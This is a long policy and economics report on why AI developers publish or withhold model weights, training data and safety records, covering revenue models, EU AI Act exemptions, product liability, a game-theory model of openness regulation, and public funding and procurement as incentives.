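Companies earn money from closed models through per-token fees, subscriptions such as ChatGPT Plus, and charges for adapting a model to a client's own data (Jamison and Yu, 2026, *Competing for the Future of AI*). This income is easier to collect if customers can't get the model elsewhere.

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training a model, then sells access for $3 per million tokens, of which $1 covers computing. It recovers the $500 million after selling 250 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, another company can host the same model and charge $1.10, because that company has no training costs to recover. The developer then has to match that price and earns almost nothing towards the $500 million. *A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies*, from the US law and economics research group ICLE, warns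 that companies may invest less in open models because such models are hard to make money from.

Closing a model also makes it harder to copy, though not impossible. A rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers, which is known as distillation. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of this earlier in 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta had been struggling to keep up with closed rivals, so it stood to gain from this principle. Because output probabilities and raw chains of thought would help a rival copy a model, closed developers have a reason to hide them, but auditors want them too.

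Keeping a model closed also lets its developer keep control over misuse. AI Frontiers reports that in 2025 Meta cited "novel safety concerns" when it suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models private. Safety and income are both reasons to keep a model closed, so we can't tell from a company's statements which matters more to it. Safety is a good reason not to let everyone download the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse an auditor who would examine them on the developer's own servers.

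Lawsuits give developers a particular reason to keep training data secret. An author who suspects that a developer copied a book has to show that the book was in the training data, and publishing the dataset would provide that evidence. Publishing only the weights reveals much less, although a model may sometimes reproduce text from its training data. This motive is an inference from what a lawsuit requires, and a company worried about being sued has little reason to admit it.

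### Opening a model that trails the best

A company gives up less income by publishing a model when few customers would pay extra for it. Jamison and Yu cite a 2025 study by Habibi, which found that the incentive to publish may decline as a model's quality approaches the frontier. OpenAI and Meta have both followed this pattern.

In August 2025, just before releasing the stronger GPT-5, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years. OpenAI had pledged to release "strong" open models that developers could freely modify, and it approved gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the frontier. AI Frontiers also credits open Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with reviving American companies' interest in openness. Applying this explanation to OpenAI is an inference, but a plausible one, since OpenAI had no recent open model to offer developers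 who wanted to run their own.

Meta has changed course twice. It once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny", but in 2025 it delayed the release of its largest open model, Llama Behemoth. Then in August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, and Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* for distributing superintelligence widely. According to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Meta released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 three weeks later and would not say whether it would publish the weights.

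In October Meta announced its best model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model, followed a few days later. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta said the company kept Muse Wonder proprietary for security and performance reasons.

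Zuckerberg's wish to distribute AI widely doesn't explain why Meta published the weaker model and kept the stronger one. In his essay he promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power, and Meta could provide both without publishing any weights. In 2023 he gave a more commercial reason for opening the Llama models, which Jamison and Yu summarise as expanding market share and building an ecosystem around Meta. Habibi's finding fits Meta's choice better, but so does Wang's explanation, because a company's most capable model is also likely to be its most dangerous.

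Some open models are close to the frontier on at least some tasks. In Amazon's (2026) comparison on the coding test DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, solved 77.9% of the tasks, more than any closed model tested. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, however, Kimi solved 13.1%, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%. Moonshot could probably charge a good price for access to such a model, so it needs another way to profit from publishing it.

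### Charging for something else

Moonshot seeks a share of what other companies earn from its models. Its licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, lets most people use and modify the model freely. A company that hosts models for others needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技.

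Some smaller cloud companies have signed revenue-sharing agreements. In August Moonshot was also in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30% of their K3 revenue, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). If one of them sold $100 million of K3 services on those terms, Moonshot would receive up to $30 million without supplying any computers, which it is short of. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new users because of computing limits.

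In the invented example above, competition between hosts pushed the price down almost to the cost of computing. This doesn't seem to have happened with K3. Moonshot and the independent hosts Together AI and Modal all charged about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. 腾讯科技 found no evidence that Moonshot sets its partners' prices, but hosts that owe Moonshot a share of their revenue have less room to undercut it. Muse Spark Open's licence also requires large companies to make a separate agreement with Meta, and Lambert says other prominent developers use such terms to set up revenue sharing.

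Amazon can profit from an open model without charging for the licence. A complement is something people buy to go with a product, such as ink for a printer. Jamison and Yu describe a theoretical model by Leisten in which a developer that can sell a profitable complement, such as hosting, does best by giving its AI model away. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. It said customers had asked for control over their AI, so they could run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data.

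Amazon also rents out computers, and customers can run Ergo on them through Bedrock, its hosting service, at more than 400 tokens a second. A faster version, in limited preview, reaches 2,200 on Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Anyone can download the weights, but people who want that speed have to pay Amazon for it. The stated and inferred motives are compatible, since customers who want control over a model may still rent the hardware.

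### Customers who want their own copy

Mistral, a Paris company, announced its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights later that month. Mistral says it wants developers, companies and institutions to "own, customize, and control their AI". This stated motive is also its business plan, because it sells that independence as "sovereign AI". A hospital or defence contractor that runs its own copy doesn't have to send its data to the developer. AI Frontiers contrasts this technical protection with a closed provider's promise of privacy, which customers can't check.

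Customers with the weights can also test a model before relying on it. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, tried Mistral Large 4 on a private benchmark for finding security flaws in source code. It reported that the model found about as many of the flaws as other leading models did, at an attractive cost. Booz Allen also valued being able to adapt the model and run it where clients' rules require their data to stay. Mistral published these remarks as an endorsement, so they are weak evidence of the model's quality, but better evidence that a customer wanted to learn whether the model worked for its purpose and what it would cost.

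*Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights. Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested only the preview therefore tested a noticeably different model from the one Mistral published, though outsiders can at least repeat the tests on the final weights.

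### Outside developers, reputation and recruitment

Developers who build on an open model can make it more useful and help its owner improve the next one. By August 2025, people had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, 140,000 of Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models, according to AI Frontiers. Jamison and Yu tried to estimate how much this outside work is worth to the owners. They used records from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, together with the models' documentation to estimate how openness affected the number of developers who adopted each model.

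Jamison and Yu concluded that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. If opening a model costs its owner $100 million in lost income, for example, it brings in less than $50 million at first. The owner must expect more than $50 million in later benefits to justify the decision. They attribute these later benefits mainly to what owners learn from outside developers, which improves future models and attracts more users.

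The estimate depends on assuming that owners chose the level of openness that was best for them. Jamison and Yu set the cost of openness to match those choices, and treat any cost that the immediate benefits don't cover as long-term value. That remainder could also include prestige, recruitment, political favour or mistakes. They call the estimates preliminary. They studied companies that already publish models, such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so their results can't show what would persuade Anthropic to publish one.

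Owners may also learn less from outside developers than the theory requires, because owners can't see how people use private copies. One unsettled question in Moonshot's talks with the large cloud companies was what usage data Moonshot would receive.

Companies care about the reputation that an open model brings. Meta put "The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date" in the title of its announcement, and Amazon ranked Ergo first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reported. The market also lacked strong Western open-weight models. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert also finds that developers adopt Western models far more often than Chinese ones of similar size and ability.

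This reputation may have political value too. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models to help them compete better with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). An open model may also help a company recruit, since researchers like to work on things their peers can see and use. But this appeal is hard to separate from that of pay and computing resources, and Meta doesn't mention recruitment in its announcement of Muse Spark Open.

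### Why the data and safety records stay private

Nearly all of these motives are reasons to publish weights. Without them, customers can't run or adapt their own copy, hosts can't sell access, and outside developers can't build new versions. Few customers need the training data for any of these purposes, and publishing it could help rivals and people who want to sue.

| Part | Use to a typical customer | Commercial reason to withhold it | What auditors can't check well without it |
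|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference code | Running and adapting the model | Lost income from access | The model's internals and behaviour after retraining |
| Training data | Little | Help to rivals, evidence for lawsuits | Copyrighted or private content, the origin of a bias |
| Training code | Little, without the money to train a model | Help to rivals | Whether the developer trained the model as it claims |
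| Internal safety reports | Some, when comparing models | Evidence of known faults, ideas for attackers | What the developer knew before release |
| Usage logs | Little | Other customers' private information | How people use and misuse the service |

Meta released Muse Spark Open with a model card that gave detailed results, and said the model had met Meta's own thresholds for release. But it promised the full report on the model's safety evaluations only "soon", so customers could start using the model before outsiders could read it. Meta had also given the open version extra safety training, so an audit of that version doesn't automatically apply to the Muse Spark models that Meta hosts.

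Outsiders can check some of what developers claim about open models. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests drawn from three named test sets, and anyone with enough computing power can try those requests on the published weights. Mistral also advertises the model's "clear lineage from inception to release". An auditor couldn't confirm that from the weights alone and would also need records of the training data and of any other models Mistral used to develop it.

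Nvidia's Nemotron is a partial exception, since it comes with its training code and some of its training data. The idea of complements may explain why. Nvidia sells the chips that other companies use to train models, so it can gain when more people can train their own. A company that makes its money from access to a finished model has no such reason to publish its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes everything for its OLMo models, is a non-profit.

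### Do buyers and insurers reward inspection?

A buyer who tests a model may not pay more for one that somebody else has audited. Good evidence of demand for audited models would be a higher price for an audited model than for a similar unaudited one, a purchase contract that depended on an outside report, or an insurance discount for users of an audited model.

The 2026 releases offer only indirect evidence. Booz Allen spent its own time testing Mistral Large 4, so it evidently valued the results. Mistral advertised the model's refusal rate, which suggests that some customers care about safety scores. Neither example shows that anyone paid extra for an independent audit. Moonshot badly wants an audit in the negotiations over Kimi K3, but its purpose is to count the tokens that cloud companies sell, so that Moonshot gets its full share.

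Buyers have reason to check for faults that would cost them money, such as code that doesn't work or a leak of their own data. They have less reason to pay for an audit of harm to other people. Rotterdam, for example, used the fraud model, but welfare recipients bore the consequences of its unfair scores. With open weights, buyers may also wait for someone else to pay for the audit, because one published report can serve them all.

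Insurers could give buyers and developers a stronger reason to pay for audits. Suppose a company that uses an AI model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss that its insurer would have to cover. The expected cost to the insurer is $200,000 a year. If an audit and the resulting repairs halve the risk, the insurer can reduce the premium by up to $100,000 without losing money on average. The company gains if the audit and repairs cost less than the discount.

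For this to work, the insurer needs evidence that audited systems cause fewer or smaller losses, and it may learn little from a past audit if the model has since changed. An insurer that relied on tests of Mistral's preview, for instance, would have needed new tests three weeks later. Insurers might also ask for the internal safety reports and incident records that developers have least reason to publish. They can read these in confidence, so a discount could persuade a developer to open its records to inspectors while keeping the model closed to everyone else.

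## Legal exemptions as a reward for openness

A government can add to these commercial motives by lifting legal duties from developers who publish their models. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork, and the EU's product-liability rules don't apply to non-commercial open-source software.

### What the AI Act lifts

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and fit into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Under Article 53 of the Act, the developer of such a model has to:

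- write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to regulators on request
- give information about the model to companies that build it into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content that the model learned from.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Developers of qualifying open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation, inform product makers or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open release may reveal little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. The EU has since amended the Act, but the exemption's wording is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of July 2026.

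The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, has already provided a lot of transparency.

The Act has a separate exclusion for open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than the models inside them. The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exclusion "surprisingly limited" because it doesn't cover systems that the Act prohibits or classes as high-risk. For example, an open-source tool for screening job applicants would still fall under the high-risk rules.

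### Who qualifies for the exemption

The developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It must also publish information about the model's architecture and use, including its abilities, its limits and what a company needs to build it into a product.

The Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require large users to get a further licence. The Llama 3.1 and Kimi K3 licences do not qualify because both require some large companies to get a separate agreement.

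A licence can require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One paragraph allows no limits on use other than credit and sharing terms, but a later one accepts proportionate limits on uses that would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence could probably ban building weapons, but a long list of forbidden uses might not be acceptable.

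The developer also can't require payment for the model, because a compulsory fee limits the wide sharing that the exemption rewards. The Commission defines payment broadly to include charging businesses for a model that academics get free, making users buy support, and offering the model only on the developer's own website with fees or advertising. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. Optional extras don't count, so a company can publish a model for free and sell hosting or a premium version alongside it. Amazon's paid hosting of Ergo would therefore not by itself disqualify that model.

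Even a model with a fully compliant licence loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that are specific to the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models individually. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per training token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would come to 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Doubling either number would raise the total to 1.8 × 10^25, well above it.

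Developers of these models must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these risks, so the Act doesn't lift any of its duties at this level just because a model is open.

The exemption matters mainly for models between the two compute thresholds, which is a fairly narrow range. Most models below 10^23 operations have no Article 53 duties to be exempted from. The Act presumes that models above 10^25 are too risky to exempt, so the developer of a frontier model can't gain the exemption by publishing the model.

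The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have to work out for themselves whether they qualify, so one with an unusual licence risks a fine if it skips the paperwork.

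### Product liability

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Its introductory recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), specifically include AI systems. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of ...".

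This exclusion matters because developers can't get the same protection from a licence. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but under the directive such a clause has no effect against an injured person.

A developer supplies software commercially if it charges a price, or if it takes personal data and uses it for more than security or compatibility. A company that asks for nothing in return can also be acting commercially. A non-profit that posts a model on a public website would normally be outside the directive, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid hosting might be covered. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

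A manufacturer that builds non-commercial open-source software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software, and the software's author is not. Suppose a volunteer group publishes a model for reading X-rays and a company sells a scanner that uses it. A patient injured by the scanner can claim compensation from the company.

The AI Act and the liability directive can treat the same model differently. A company that publishes a small model under a free licence and sells optional hosting may avoid the AI Act's documentation duties but still be liable for defects. A non-profit that publishes a very large model gets no exemption from the AI Act but may be outside the liability directive. The directive doesn't define open source for AI models. Its recitals refer to software whose source code is openly shared, so it is unclear whether publishing only the weights qualifies for the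 exemption.

The exclusion has limited value to developers because the directive covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. Discrimination and privacy violations alone don't create liability under the directive, so Rotterdam's welfare recipients couldn't have used it to claim for unfair risk scores.

### Open-washing

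A legal exemption makes the "open source" label more valuable, so a loose definition gives developers a reason to publish just enough to qualify. *Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the AI Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. It also objects that developers call models such as Llama open while restricting their use. The Commission's guidelines largely deal with this second objection by listing restrictions that disqualify a licence, but they don't require developers to publish training data.

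In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) used ratings from an earlier survey to calculate the share of each model's parts that were fully closed. The share was 80% for Llama 3, which anyone could download, and 82% for GPT-4, which nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could. It was zero for EleutherAI's Pythia. This measure counts every part equally, so it understates how much more researchers could do with Llama's weights than with GPT-4's API. But it shows how much of a model a developer can withhold while advertising it as open.

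If Meta had removed the restrictions from Llama 3's licence, it could have met the Act's test of openness without releasing its training data or code.

Governments don't agree on what counts as an open-source model. Qiu and colleagues report that Singapore's framework for generative AI expects such a model to come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it from scratch. Hardly any commercial model would meet that standard. A US bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, mentioned a possible exemption for open-source models without defining them, so a developer could have argued that almost any downloadable model qualified.

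### Documents that nobody has to write

The exemption can also make an open model harder to audit, because it lets developers skip many of the documents that an auditor needs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what the technical documentation must contain. This is how the duties of the two kinds of developer compare, for models without systemic risk:

| Information | Exempt open-source developer | Developer without the exemption |
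|---|---|---|
| Weights | Publishes them | Can keep them private |
| Architecture | Publishes it | Records it for regulators |
| Summary of training content | Publishes it | Publishes it |
| How the developer obtained, selected and filtered its data | No duty to record it | Records it for regulators |
| Main design choices and the reasons for them | No duty to record them | Records them for regulators |
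| Training and testing process, with test results | No duty to record it | Records it for regulators |
| Computing power and energy | No duty to record them | Records them for regulators |

Suppose a model gives worse medical advice in Arabic than in English because its developer's spam filter removed most of the Arabic medical text. If the model is open, an auditor can measure the difference and try to fix it with further training. But the auditor can't see the filter in the weights, and the developer may never have documented how it worked. If the model is closed, the developer should have a record of the filtering, but only regulators have a right to ask for it.

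Exemptions also limit what regulators can learn. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers in August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An exempt developer can answer such a request only from whatever records it happened to keep.

The liability exclusion has a similar effect. Under the directive, an injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. These rules don't apply to developers outside the directive, although other national laws may still apply.

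The EU still requires a training summary for open models because an open release may reveal little about the data. The same argument applies to the developer's filters, design choices and internal tests, which auditors can't see in the weights either. A better exemption would still require developers to document these, but let them meet the requirement by publishing the documentation. Auditors would then have both the model and a record of how it was built and tested. Writing the documentation could discourage volunteers and small research groups, but a law could keep the full exemption for them and apply the stricter condition to companies.

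### A game between a regulator and two companies

Stricter conditions might lead developers to publish more, or to give up on the exemption and stay closed. Qiu and colleagues study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide. Their game has a regulator, a developer that has already built a general-purpose model, and a second company that adapts the model to a particular use. The last of these is called the adapter below. The game uses these symbols:

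- ω is the model's openness, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open).
- θ is the openness that the regulator requires for the exemption.
- p is the penalty, or the cost of complying with the rules, for a developer whose ω is below θ.
- α₀ is the model's performance before the adapter improves it, and α₁ is its performance afterwards. The model's revenue is equal to α₁.
- δ is the developer's share of the revenue if the model is closed. The share shrinks as the model becomes more open.
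- ε is the benefit to the developer's reputation from openness, per unit of revenue.
- c is the cost of running the model, per unit of performance.

The regulator announces θ and p. The two companies then bargain over δ, the developer chooses ω, and the adapter decides how much to improve the model. Their payoffs are:

developer = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p (only if ω < θ)

adapter = [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

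A developer that opens its model gains reputation and saves on hosting, but loses income from access and has to pay to document and release the model. The adapter can improve an open model more cheaply, but has to run more of it on its own computers. The adapter does best by stopping when a further improvement would cost more than it earns, which gives:

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

### A worked example

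In this example, a model has performance α₀ = 1, a reputation benefit ε of 0.15 and an operating cost c of 0.01. Qiu and colleagues let the companies bargain over δ, but the example assumes an even split, δ = 0.5, for simplicity.

If the developer keeps the model almost completely closed, ω is close to 0 and the adapter can't improve anything. The developer receives 0.5 in revenue and pays 0.01 to run the model, so its payoff is 0.49 − p.

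Suppose the regulator sets θ at 0.2 and the developer just meets it. The adapter improves the model's performance to

α₁ = 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.002)/2 ≈ 1.06

and the developer's payoff is

(0.03 + 0.4) × 1.06 − 0.2 − 0.01 × 1.06 × 0.8 ≈ 0.25.

Opening is better for the developer if 0.49 − p is less than this, so a penalty above about 0.24 is enough. (The paper's own formula gives 0.27, because it assumes the same final performance whether the developer opens the model or not.)

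If θ is 0.5, the adapter improves the model more, to about 1.19, but the developer loses more income and pays more for the release. Its payoff is

(0.075 + 0.25) × 1.19 − 0.5 − 0.01 × 1.19 × 0.5 ≈ −0.12.

The developer would rather not release the model at all, which gives it a payoff of 0. No penalty can make it open, and a penalty above 0.49 drives it out of the market. These are its best choices at three levels of penalty:

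| Penalty | Threshold of 0.2 | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stays closed, earns 0.39 | Stays closed, earns 0.39 |
| 0.3 | Opens to 0.2, earns 0.25 | Stays closed, earns 0.19 |
| 0.6 | Opens to 0.2, earns 0.25 | Withdraws, earns 0 |

With these numbers and an even split, no penalty works once the threshold is above about 0.40. But if the developer could bargain for a share δ of 1, opening to 0.5 would give it about 0.14, so a large enough penalty could work. The adapter might well agree, because δ applies only to the revenue that the developer still controls. The adapter would get about 0.53, slightly more than the 0.50 it gets from a closed model with an even split.

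Under a law like the AI Act, a penalty too low to change a developer's choice still has some benefit, because a closed developer complies partly by writing documentation, which is useful to regulators. Qiu and colleagues call the result of such a low penalty a deadweight loss, meaning that companies lose money and nobody gains any openness. That is too pessimistic for this kind of law, and would better describe a fee with no paperwork.

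### Weak and strong models

Qiu and colleagues find that regulation can benefit both companies when the model starts out weak. In one of their examples, with α₀ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the developer keeps its model closed if there is no regulation. A threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05 change the outcome as follows:

| | No regulation | Threshold 0.6, penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | about 0 | 0.6 |
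| Developer's share δ | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Final performance | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Adapter's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

The developer has little to lose by opening a weak model, and the adapter can improve it a lot. But the developer doesn't open it voluntarily, because with a share of 0.53 it would earn only about 0.02. The penalty changes the bargain between the companies and gives the developer a higher share, which makes opening worthwhile.

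A strong model is profitable while closed, so opening it costs the developer more. In that case, regulation can move income from the developer to the adapter, but it can't make both better off. In the worked example, opening the model to 0.2 raises the adapter's payoff from 0.50 to about 0.62 and lowers the developer's from 0.49 to 0.25, so their combined payoff falls by about 0.13. Qiu and colleagues recommend penalties that vary with a model's performance or operating costs, because the developer of a very profitable model may pay a flat penalty rather than comply.

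This finding suggests that the EU's exemption is too small to persuade developers to open their strongest models, even if those models could qualify. A developer that stays closed can avoid fines by complying, so its penalty for staying closed is mostly the cost of writing documents. In the worked example, the penalty has to take about half of the developer's profit to make opening worthwhile. If that profit were $490 million, the paperwork would have to cost more than $240 million, which isn't plausible. The exemption is more likely to influence a developer that already plans to publish a smaller model. Such a developer might, for instance, drop a limit on large users from its licence in order to qualify.

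### What the game leaves out

The game reduces openness to a single number, which Nobel and colleagues criticise lawmakers for doing. A developer could reach a threshold by publishing either its weights or its training data and code, but these would help auditors answer different questions. Qiu and colleagues accept that a definition with several dimensions may be better.

The game also has only one developer. In a real market, a rival's open model can reduce what a closed one earns, so a smaller penalty might be enough to persuade the closed model's developer to open it. Companies may also aim for an official threshold because their competitors do, even if missing it would cost them very little. Both effects would make an exemption a stronger incentive than the worked example implies.

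The game's most serious omission is safety. The developer's costs include managing the risks of a release, but no term covers harm to anyone else, and better performance counts as a benefit even if it makes the model better at helping criminals. If opening the model in the worked example caused expected harm h to the public, the release would be worthwhile only if its other public benefits exceeded 0.13 + h.

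For a weak model, h is probably small and both companies may gain from opening it. h may be large for a strong model, and the regulator also needs a larger penalty to get that model opened. The EU refuses the exemption to models with systemic risk, so it at least avoids rewarding developers for publishing the models that could do the most damage.

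## Public money, procurement, liability and copyright as inducements to open

The EU's exemption saves a developer some paperwork, which is worth far less than the income from a strong closed model. Governments can also offer computing power, contracts, protection from lawsuits, gentler treatment in competition cases, or cash. The US has tried offering computing power and contracts on a small scale, but most of the others are still proposals.

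### The US position on open models

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, described open models as useful to start-ups, to organisations that can't send sensitive data to a vendor, and to academics, who often need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The administration also hoped that American open models would become worldwide standards. But it left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised only a supportive environment, mainly through easier access to computing power.

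The signals since then have been mixed. In August 2026 the White House published a national security technology strategy that listed 15 critical areas. Its 24 pages do not mention open weights, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026). The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the White House described its lists as incomplete and a separate AI plan was still due.

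That month the White House also finalised a framework for the voluntary vetting of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework wouldn't cover open-weight models. The White House still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An exemption from a voluntary review gives developers little reason to publish weights. It also excludes from review the models that developers can't correct after release, whereas Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest testing for the most capable open releases.

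Software companies don't seem to take access to open models for granted. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve it (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Computing power and grants

Most universities and small companies cannot afford to train a large model. A government can supply the computing power on condition that the recipient publishes the result.

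The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is giving $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind OLMo, and Nvidia is adding $77 million. Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* reports that Ai2 will spend five years building models for scientific research and will release them with their complete weights and training data. The project's computers were running by May 2026, when Ai2 reported the first results in *Open by design* (2026). An image and video model with 8 billion parameters beat its 72-billion-parameter predecessor on key tests, and Ai2 published nine new datasets with it. A new language model matched earlier ones, in some cases with about half the training data.

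Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If a developer spends $100 million and publishes only the final weights, other teams may have to repeat $82 million worth of experiments. Ai2 also publishes its methods, intermediate versions and training data. Yuan He, then at Oxford, studied how the frequency of names in training data affects whether a model treats equivalent facts alike, and credits the full openness of Ai2's OLMo models with making the work possible.

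In France, public research agencies gave a computing grant worth about €3 million to BigScience, an international project of more than 1,000 researchers. BigScience trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that handled 46 human languages, on a public supercomputer near Paris and published the weights in July 2022. Although BLOOM was publicly funded, its licence forbade some uses, so it falls short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

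The US Department of Energy launched a further programme, the Genesis Open Models Initiative, in August 2026. Its first model will be Genesis-Science-1, which the department is developing with Arcee, an American open-model company. The Department of Energy (2026) didn't name a budget in its announcement. It is asking universities, companies and laboratories for data, test tasks and open-weight models. Contributors whose material it selects get early access for evaluation and credit in the technical report, and they can set conditions on how the department handles what they provide.

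The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* lists the model's weights, a technical report and some public demonstration material for release, but not the training data. An auditor may therefore be able to trace a fault in an Ai2 model to its training data, but not one in Genesis-Science-1. A grant-maker that wants auditable models has to make release of the training data a condition of the grant.

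Other public help with computing has weaker conditions or none. NSF's National AI Research Resource pilot has given researchers and educators access to computing power and data since 2024, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The Action Plan also proposes a better financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics could buy it without signing long contracts. A start-up could use that cheaper power to train a closed model.

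None of this is likely to tempt the leading closed developers. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA & NSF to Build Fully Open AI Models for Science* compares the $152 million for Ai2 with the more than $13 billion that OpenAI has received from Microsoft alone. The leading developers also supply computing power to the government. In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's wider programme for AI in science (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

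### The government as a customer

Nobel and colleagues suggest that agencies give open systems extra points in competitive bidding, or reserve some contracts for them. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 on quality and price, then adds 10 points for published weights. An open model that scores 80 before the bonus would beat a closed model that scores 88, but lose to one that scores 92. With this preference, the agency would sometimes accept a weaker or more expensive model.

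Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would limit the purchasing preference for open-weight models to agencies that benefit most from running and adapting their own copies, such as the Department of Energy. Its laboratories may need to keep the same version of a model for years, run it on their own computers and avoid depending on a company's API. But a closed developer could meet these needs by installing a private copy in a government data centre, so a purchasing rule would get the weights released only if it explicitly required publication.

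The US government already sets conditions on the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models free from "top-down ideological bias" (CSET, *Trump's Plan for AI*). The order covers a model's outputs and gives no one access to its internals, but agencies could use the same kind of rule to require inspection. Nobel and colleagues cite the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local agencies that wrote shared purchasing policies and got vendors to comply with them.

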